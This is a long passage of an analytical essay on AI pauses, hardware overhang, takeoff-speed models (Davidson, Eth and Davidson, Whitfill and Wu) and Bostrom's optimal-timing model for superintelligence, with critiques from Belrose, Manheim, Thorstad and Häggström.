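Nora Belrose, in her essay for the Forum debate, *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), expected a pause to fail gradually and then end abruptly. Some researchers would move to countries that had not joined, or stay at home and rent hardware abroad. Those who left would tend to be the least concerned about safety. Training hardware would get cheaper and smaller, so the pause would become harder to enforce every year. As outside countries caught up, the pausing countries would face pressure to lift their restrictions all at once, which would make a dangerously fast takeoff more likely.

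David Manheim, another participant, called this a straw man. He agreed that a temporary pause followed by no limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said that nobody was proposing one. He wanted governments to begin by monitoring compute and enforcing existing laws, then negotiate lasting international rules that would allow powerful systems only after developers had shown them to be safe. Belrose replied that a global agreement was very unlikely, so a stop-gap would be temporary whatever its purpose.

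If regulators do keep control, the overhang need not cause a jump. In the two-year example with yearly doubling, they could replace the ban with a cap that doubled every year. Developers would use a quarter of the compute their hardware allowed, superhuman AI would arrive two years late, and the interval would still be ten years. But the cap would have to last all ten years, and anyone who broke it could immediately gain a fourfold advantage.

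So the overhang objection is mainly a prediction that agreements will break down. Belrose doubted that countries would honor one, while Manheim pointed to the successful bans on human cloning and ozone-damaging chemicals. Neither ban is a close match, because countries had much less to lose by giving up those technologies than they would by giving up a lead in AI.

Belrose worried more about global tyranny than about overhang. She put the chance of such a tyranny at 30% to 40% if a worldwide pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from technical failures of alignment at 1% to 2%. On those figures, a successful pause would be a mistake even if no chips accumulated. Manheim answered that countries could use an ordinary treaty with inspections, as they do for nuclear weapons, without creating a world government.

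### What a pause would have to cover

A pause might stop large training runs, chip production, algorithm research, or some combination. The simple example left out algorithms. Suppose they improve threefold a year, the historical rate Scher and colleagues use, and chips double every year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year without a pause. The table compares two-year pauses that begin when general AI is within reach.

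| What the pause stops | Build-up of effective compute | Delay to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 36-fold | None |
| Training runs and chip production | 9-fold | 9 months |
| Training runs and algorithm research | 4-fold | 15 months |
| All three | None | 24 months |

During a pause that covers only training runs, new chips and untried algorithms both accumulate. The stock of algorithms is probably smaller than the table shows, because developers need large training runs to fully test ideas that work best at large scale. Better algorithms might also make general AI possible with less compute than the limit allows, and its owner could then legally run copies on all the accumulated chips.

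If governments also stop chip production, the hardware overhang stops growing but remains, and algorithms continue to improve. In this example, stopping algorithm research instead gives a longer delay because the example assumes that algorithms improve faster than chips.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute), propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit both training and research. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the largest run known by mid-2026, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

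Under the agreement, owners could keep using their chips to run existing AI and factories could keep making more, so the hardware overhang would grow, though under inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break the agreement and build superhuman AI before others could stop it. By a rough calculation, a single data center with the power of 1.5 million H100s could repeat the largest known training run in about ten days. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it preserves the benefits of today's AI and seems more politically realistic.

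*Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023) deals with the overhang of copies more directly. It proposes that an international agency limit the compute used to run AI as well as to train it, and that hardware report its use to the agency. The limit on running AI would still matter if somebody trained a general AI in secret, because its owner could not legally run millions of copies.

Restricting research is the most unusual part of the plan by Scher and colleagues, who admit that it is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because, as algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller amounts of hardware. Sixteen H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year of training. The largest known run used about 2,500 times as many, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, sixteen chips could match its results after about seven years of further research,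 and ordinary home computers might eventually be enough.

Sudden advances also pose a problem for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such discovery during a pause.

Banning research is much harder than counting chips, because people can do some of it with a notebook. Scher and colleagues hope a ban can work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. They would also have to prevent research by AI. The plan is meant to begin before AI can do much of the work of improving AI, because after that the world would need to control how people run models as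 well as how they train them. By September 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

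## 2023 onward: models of how long the interval would last

AIs that do AI research can improve their own software without waiting for more chips. If they do so fast enough, hardware growth no longer determines the length of the interval between the first general AI and superhuman AI, and the argument for building general AI early loses its main support. Since 2023, several groups have modeled this feedback loop, at first mostly with guesses and more recently with some data from AI companies.

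AI has already begun to contribute to AI research, though people still direct the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's measurement of the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### Davidson's model

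Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Most of this period comes before the first general AI, but the model also has implications for the interval between it and superhuman AI.

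The model is built around the effective compute of the largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Davidson's best guess was that, with the algorithms of 2020, training an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 operations and training a general AI would take 10^36. Effective compute would therefore have to grow 10,000-fold between the two. The evidence for this figure is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from the first AI to the second, which would make the gap about 100,000-fold. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ gives a gap of only about 100-fold. Davidson thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

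The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Work out from this what share of tasks AI can do, both in the economy and in research on software and chips.
3. Add the AIs' work to that of human researchers, and calculate how much software and chips improve.
4. Update economic output and spending on chips, then start again.

In a simple version of Davidson's model, people alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year, so crossing the gap would take about eight years. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a limit, and spending on chips would double every three years.

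Automation speeds up research, but until AI can do everything, the tasks left to people limit the gain. If AI does a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remainder, which makes research 1/(1−*x*) times as fast. AIs can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which speeds up research further, but Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AIs couldn't make it more than 1/(1−*x*)^3 times as fast. Research would therefore be 2 to 8 times as fast when AI does half the tasks, and 4 to 64 times as fast when it does three quarters.

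In the full model, automation shortened takeoff from about 12 years to 5. When Davidson ran it many times with randomly chosen inputs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

Davidson expected superhuman AI less than a year after the first general AI. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and general AI would multiply software research effort by more than ten. If progress sped up in proportion to effort, software efficiency would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold gain. Hardware progress alone would take 15 years to produce the same gain. But progress would speed up this much only if good ideas don't get harder to find and the AIs don't have to wait for experiments. Most of the later debate has been about those two conditions.

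### Early and fast

Davidson's results depend heavily on how much compute a general AI needs. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post about the report, gives a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a 50% chance of one shorter than three years. If general AI needed about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, those chances would rise to 40% and 70%.

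There are two reasons for this. The gap between 20% and 100% automation can't be larger than the gap between today's training runs and general AI, so a low requirement for general AI means a small gap. And if AI becomes valuable while its developers use only a small share of the world's chips, they can cross much of that gap in a year or so just by using more chips.

Davidson's result seems to contradict Sandberg, who expected an early general AI to have a slow takeoff, because the two varied different things. Sandberg held the required hardware fixed and varied the date when researchers find the software. Davidson varied the required hardware, and a low requirement makes general AI arrive early while leaving plenty of chips to spare. Whether an early general AI has a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on whether it is early because researchers found the software quickly or because the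 task needed less compute than people thought.

Recent progress suggests that Davidson overestimated the compute needed to automate cognitive work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, the largest training run known by mid-2026 was equivalent to about 3 × 10^29 operations with 2019 algorithms, about 300 times less than Davidson thought an AI would need to do a fifth of cognitive work. Yet AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Programming may be unusually easy to automate, but this is still some reason to expect the faster takeoffs.

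Weaker AIs also affect when general AI arrives. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* points out that, for a given compute requirement, a faster takeoff means general AI arrives later, because the systems before it do less to speed up research.

### The software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research. In their simple example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs.

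Suppose each AI writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the number of AIs from one to two. The first doubling then takes two months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two AIs need three months for the second doubling, four AIs need four and a half months for the third, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, two AIs finish the second in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The whole infinite series would be over in eight months, though physical limits would stop it before then. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

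The balance depends on a quantity called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. To double efficiency again, the AIs must multiply all the research done so far by 2^(1/*r*), but they now have twice as many researchers. So

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last one}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because this ratio is then less than one, and slows down when *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, as in one of Eth and Davidson's examples.

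| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

Progress that eventually slows can still be fast at first. At an *r* of 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months. Effective compute currently takes more than a year to grow that much, even with new chips and larger budgets.

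The table is based on the equation Shulman used in 2008 for emulated researchers, with an added assumption about how their efficiency grows. Here too, a project with twice as many chips would complete each doubling in half the time.

### Estimates of *r*

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the human effort behind it. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson found that efficiency improved by about 28% a year while the number of computer scientists grew by about 7%, which makes *r* about 4. They warn against trusting that figure much because its assumptions are questionable.

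Epoch AI's analyses of single fields gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. Eth and Davidson raised these numbers because they leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities, then lowered them because human researchers had always had a growing supply of chips. Their final guess was between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds in the table to a range from 85 years to three months.

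Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work, although the estimates of *r* are not theirs.

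Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold a year, for all the software that goes into a model. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate would make *r* about 0.4 and the highest 2.5, while the common estimate of threefold a year would make it 1.2. Outsiders also know little about how fast research effort is growing, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

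Yudkowsky had described the same threshold in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by comparing it to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of AI research could likewise depend heavily on small changes in *r* near 1 and on steps that take a fixed amount of time, such as training a new model.

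### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

*r* applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They multiply three effects: that of research effort on software, that of better software on AI, and that of better AI on research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if no other input grows.

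They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents. They call this a rough calculation and note that the gain per point has recently been rising.

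### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training models. A company with a million artificial researchers and a fixed number of chips might therefore have far more ideas than it could try. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called this limit on testing the strongest objection to the view that software improvements could drive rapid AI progress, though not a decisive one.

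How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with the following function, in which *R* is useful research, *C* is the compute for experiments, and *L* is the amount of thinking by people or AIs. For simplicity, *C* and *L* have equal weight here.

$$R = \left(\tfrac12\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

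The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is high when one input can easily replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and *L* alone grows a thousandfold. If σ is 2, research becomes about 270 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, it never becomes more than twice as fast, however many AIs the company runs. If σ is 0, more thinking doesn't help, because every idea needs its own experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies from changes in the relative prices of compute and labor. Their first model suggested that the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their second model, in which experiments close to the size of the largest models need more compute as those models grow, gave a σ of about zero. They had little data, especially on wages and research compute.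 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

The two results differ enormously. In the next table, *r* is 1.4, the number of chips is fixed, and the first doubling again takes a month.

| What limits research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | 18% shorter | 5 months |
| Thinking and chips equally (σ = 1) | 16% longer | 21 months |
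| Chips alone (σ = 0) | 64% longer | 18 years |

In the middle row, progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. In the last row, the AIs could speed up their research only by getting more chips, so hardware would again determine how long the interval lasted.

Eth and Davidson have several replies to this objection. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Careful AIs could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from the data. They could also concentrate on methods that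 need little compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

The first reply works only if experiments can stay the same size while AI improves. When training takes less compute, researchers can run more experiments of the same size. But if they have to test each idea on something close to the best current model, they will use the saved compute to train better models and run no more experiments than before. Small tests might also miss improvements that, like the transformer, mainly help large models. Another problem, which Eth and Davidson acknowledge, is that each new scale may have made new, easy discoveries possible as the number of chips grew, and this would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

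Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. Companies could help resolve the question by measuring how well small experiments predict results at full scale, and how much more slowly their researchers work with fewer chips.

### Training runs and tasks that resist automation

Training a leading model can take three months or more even with enough chips, which is a long delay if software is supposed to double every few weeks. But a company can give up some of the gain to finish sooner. In Davidson's example, researchers who have found improvements worth a factor of 10,000 still get a factor of 3,333 if they train for one month instead of three. Companies can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. So training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, unless every important improvement needs a long run.

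A task that AI can't do might be an obstacle that is harder to overcome. In Tadepalli's model, doing one research task a million times doesn't make up for neglecting another. If better technology mostly lets AIs do more of the same work and hardly shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, those tasks soon limit the speed of progress. The definition of *r* avoids this problem because it applies only after AI can do everything, so we can't use estimates of *r* to predict how long it takes to get there.

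Progress may also come in short bursts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that consists of two processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If both use the same amount of compute at first, reducing one to zero only halves the total. AIs are likely to be best at improving things that are easy to test, such as how fast a model runs. But if chips already work at 50% of their maximum efficiency, that speed can at most double.

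Even if an explosion happens, it might be narrow. AIs could become vastly better at improving AI software while improving slowly at medicine, management or politics, where data is scarce and feedback is slow. This would not be superhuman AI in the usual sense, so the interval could last for years after AI research had become unrecognizably fast. But AIs that are superhuman at research may also be very good at finding ways to learn from less data.

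### How the forecasts compare

Forecasts of takeoff start and end at different milestones, so they can't simply be ranked from fast to slow.

| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's simulations | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can automate all of them | 2.9 years (median) |
| Davidson's judgment | First general AI | Superhuman AI | Less than a year |
| AI 2027 | AI better than the best programmers | Superhuman AI | About 9 months |
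| Chan and colleagues, if *r* stays at 1.2 to 1.9 | AI does all AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | About 1.5 years |

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI passes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superhuman around the end of that year. The project has since built a takeoff model in which, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI's abilities grow rapidly but smoothly. A short interval therefore doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, and Davidson's model has no such jumps either.

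Epoch AI's GATE model instead measures takeoff by economic output, which can make the same AI progress look much slower. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains why. If the number of machines and buildings stayed the same, going from 100 billion general AIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two, because work such as building houses can't be done by thinking alone. Laws and caution can also keep AI out of many jobs it is able to do. People watching the economy for signs of takeoff might therefore notice it only after AI had become superhuman.

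Planned Obsolescence proposes comparing views by how fast physical technology would advance after AI had automated science. On the fast view, AI improves its own software for months while the physical world hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also accelerates, but only once AI has automated the physical work of making chips and everything else it depends on. Even then, the world becomes unrecognizable within a few years, far less time than the decades or centuries of Bostrom's slow takeoff.

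### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

Some people expect no takeoff at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human intelligence. Such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Rapid growth also often ends. In 1960, researchers extrapolated world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026.

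Thorstad's second reason is that ideas get harder to find. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The chip industry's growing need for researchers is another example. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs won't remove it.

Ideas do get harder to find, but that doesn't rule out an explosion, because *r* can still be above 1 if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. For example, chip research became much less productive, yet Eth and Davidson put *r* for computing hardware at about 5 to 7. Chip progress hasn't exploded because better chips don't create more chip researchers, whereas better AI software would create more AI researchers.

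Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long the growth can last. A measurement of *r* today is weak evidence of its value after a thousandfold improvement. Bottlenecks could appear, and as Amdahl's law implies, a single one can limit overall progress. Physical limits matter too, since engineers can't shrink transistors much below the size of atoms or push unlimited power through a circuit.

Thorstad also points out that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in compute produced only steady gains in ratings.

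But steady gains can be enough if the doublings come quickly. Ten doublings of hardware speed were enough to take Stockfish from champion level to far beyond any human, but desktop computers needed well over a decade to achieve them. If AIs achieved ten doublings through software at the rate the table gives for an *r* of 1.4, a program would improve that much in five months.

The strength of Thorstad's objections therefore depends on how much AI has to improve. Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will surpass us by as much as we surpass mice, which may require accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude. Building an AI that does in a year what thousands of experts do in ten might require far less growth. Growth could stop well before AI reached the level Thorstad disputes, and the time between general and superhuman AI could still be only a year or two.

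### What hurrying costs when software improves itself

If hardware alone turns general AI into superhuman AI, finding the software earlier lengthens the interval without bringing superhuman AI closer. Software feedback undermines this conclusion. The following table uses the earlier example, in which hardware can first run a human-level AI in 2030 and doubles every 18 months, and superhuman AI requires running the equivalent of 1,000 human-level AIs.

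| After general AI exists | Superhuman AI if the software comes in 2030 | If it comes in 2040 | Interval gained by hurrying | Superhuman AI comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hardware improves | 2045 | 2045 | 10 years | 0 years |
| Required compute also halves every year | 2036 | 2042 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Software explosion | 2031 | 2040 | About 1 year | About 9 years |

In the last row, *r* is 1.4 and the first doubling of software takes three months on the hardware of 2030. The ten doublings take 14 months, even without new chips. In 2040 there are 100 times as many chips, so software only has to improve tenfold. If research goes ten times as fast with 100 times the chips, the AIs make that improvement in less than a month.

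In each row, the last two columns add up to ten years because hurrying always shortens the time before general AI by ten years. Some of those years are added to the interval, and the rest are lost because superhuman AI arrives sooner. With hardware progress alone, the interval grows by all ten years. In a software explosion it grows by about one, so for hurrying to be worthwhile, a month with general AI would have to be worth roughly nine times as much as a month without it.

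An earlier start might even make an explosion more likely. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches its physical limits, so *r* is less likely to have already fallen below 1 if AI takes over research sooner. This effect is probably small if the limits are far away, but it counts against Sandberg's hope that an early start would make the takeoff gentler.

The case for an early start is therefore much stronger if experiments limit research. If σ is close to zero, millions of artificial researchers can't make progress much faster than their chips allow, and the date of superhuman AI again depends mainly on the growth of hardware. If thinking can replace most experiments, the main effect of building general AI early is that superhuman AI also arrives early. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates supports the first case, and the other supports the second.

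## 2021 to 2026: placing the delay before or after the first general AI

People who wanted general AI early hoped this would lengthen the time between it and superhuman AI, and Altman made that hope part of OpenAI's strategy in 2023. But the length of that time also depends on what the owners of the first general AI do with it. They could build it quickly, keep it in the laboratory for a year, and only then enlarge it or release it widely. So anyone willing to accept some delay also has to decide how much should come before the first general AI and how much after.

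### How long to wait

A delay is worthwhile only while it makes AI safer faster than other dangers add up. In 2021 Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites among earlier work. Suppose that each year humanity runs a constant risk δ of destruction by something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that a safe superhuman AI would end this risk. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that an AI launched at time *t* causes a catastrophe instead. Humanity's chance of surviving both dangers is

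$$e^{-\delta t}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

The chance of surviving until launch and then succeeding is highest if the launch happens when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard δ. For example, if a launch today has an 80% chance of success and another year of research would raise that to 81%, waiting gives a relative improvement of 1.25%. Waiting that year is worthwhile if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but not if it is 2%.

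If safety research reduces *p* at a steady rate *r*, the best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to δ/(δ + *r*). With a background risk (δ) of 0.1% a year and research that cuts AI's risk (*p*) by 10% a year, that is just under 1%. A government that feared a nuclear attack and put its own background risk at 1% a year would launch when AI's risk had fallen to almost 9%. A new safety technique that cut AI's risk from 15% to 5% could therefore backfire, because that government would launch at once even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

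### The patient and the surgeon

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had favored slower hardware progress when considering everyone who might ever live, but noted that people who care only about those alive today have more reason to hurry. The 2026 paper works out what this second, "person-affecting" view implies. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could be fatal, but who will certainly die without it.

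Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superhuman AI would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 97\%$$

If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

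This compares launching immediately with never launching. When people can also wait for safety research, Bostrom's simplest model gives nearly the same rule as Binder's. The main difference is that Bostrom's background risk is an individual's chance of dying, 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. In the following table, research cuts AI's risk by 10% a year.

| Whose survival counts | Background risk per year | Launch when AI's risk falls to | Wait if AI's risk starts at 20% |
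|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| The average living person's | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |

The two rows agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it becomes safer. They differ only in what waiting costs.

Individuals would disagree in the same way. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait until the risk falls to 13%, while someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of 54%. Bostrom adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would probably favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

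Long waits make sense in these models only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if research cuts it by 90% a year. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because too many people would die before the wait reduced the risk much.

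### Hurry first, wait later

So far it hasn't mattered how much of the wait comes before general AI. Bostrom then splits the time until launch into the time it takes to develop general AI and a deliberate pause between having it and using it at full scale. Safety researchers don't know exactly what system they will have to make safe until general AI exists. Once it does, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress that slows as the easier problems run out. The model divides the time after general AI into four phases, shown here with one of the two rates that Bostrom tries for the third.

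| Phase after general AI exists | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk left at the end, as a share of the risk when general AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Fourth | Unlimited | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Suppose that research cuts the risk by 5% a year before general AI. In the first full year after general AI arrives, it cuts the risk by 43%. A year of waiting leads to about the same number of deaths in either case, so waiting just after general AI arrives provides far more safety for the same loss of life. This is why the best strategy in the model is so often to speed up first and pause later.

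The next table uses one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which general AI will arrive in ten years unless developers speed it up. It shows the best pause if that date is fixed, and the best launch date if they can bring general AI forward as much as they like. The risks at launch follow from the assumed rates of safety progress.

| AI's risk today | Best pause if general AI takes ten years | Risk at launch | Best launch if developers can hurry | Risk at launch |
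|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months | 2.7% | 3.6 months from now | 3.5% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 8% | 1.3 years from now | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 16% | 1.3 years from now | 26% |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 25% | 7.2 years from now | 31% |

In the 50% row, hurrying raises the probability of catastrophe from 16% to 26%. Hurrying is still the better choice in the model because more than a fifth of the people alive today would otherwise die during the ten years. Bostrom also assumes here that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before.

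Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It favors hurrying because AI might save people who are now dying, and pausing because of the burst. Without the burst, if research cut the risk by 5% a year throughout, someone with these preferences who faced a 20% risk would still want to launch almost immediately and would hardly pause at all.

Developers also can't match a fixed pause to the true risk, because nobody will know that risk in advance. In another version of the model, the developers begin with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and test the AI repeatedly. An AI with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, developers can launch early when an AI keeps passing, which shortens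 the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Testing has neither benefit if the developers would launch regardless of the results.

### Chips that accumulate during the pause

Bostrom's equations include death rates, discount rates, quality of life and the pace of safety research, but not hardware. In the model, a launch after a six-year pause is equally dangerous whether the number of chips has stayed the same or grown a thousandfold.

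Bostrom mentions hardware only in a list of ways that a pause might go wrong, where he repeats the familiar warning about overhang. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run a dangerous AI on home computers, and nobody could control it. But Bostrom's own advice includes a pause at a time when a general AI is ready to use every new chip.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by 43% during a 3.6-month pause and almost fivefold during a 1.3-year pause. Over 6.3 years, the best pause length for some of Bostrom's riskier cases, it would grow about 1,800-fold. Growth probably couldn't stay that fast for so long, but even at 1.5-fold a year, the stock would be 13 times as large by the end.

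If the stock of hardware grows 3.3-fold a year, it doubles every seven months. In the first phase, extra hardware would cancel the gains from safety research only if each doubling also doubled AI's risk. In the second phase, an 18% increase in risk per doubling would be enough, and in the third only 3%. If Bostrom is right about the burst, a pause of a few months is therefore worthwhile on almost any view of overhang. A pause of five or six years could easily do more harm than good unless chip production slows too.

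Adding hardware to the model would strengthen the case for hurrying in one respect, because an earlier general AI would arrive when there were fewer chips. This advantage would be smaller if hurrying attracted more money for chips, or if the AI soon learned to run on much less hardware.

What the developers pause also matters. Bostrom has in mind a halt before the AI is scaled up or widely released. If a company keeps its general AI private but lets it improve its own software, the delay uses up part of the interval before superhuman AI. In one of the examples of a software intelligence explosion, software became a thousand times as efficient in five months, so a company that delayed only the release for four months might no longer have the system it meant to study.

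### People who don't exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper for counting only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade others to care about the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, and Häggström finds it too convenient that the new paper postpones considering them. If critics object to the advice to hurry, Bostrom can answer that it is only the result of a calculation from one point of view, not a recommendation.

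The calculation also measures how long and how well people live, and mostly ignores what else they want. Bostrom argues that love for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want AI later for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want it sooner for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this leaves out anyone who cares about future generations. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. At the very least, a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

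Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the person-affecting view deserves some weight, though he doesn't claim it is correct, and that it helps to examine one part of a complicated moral question at a time. In his view, governments also come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend much more on their current citizens. On consent, he argues that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks.

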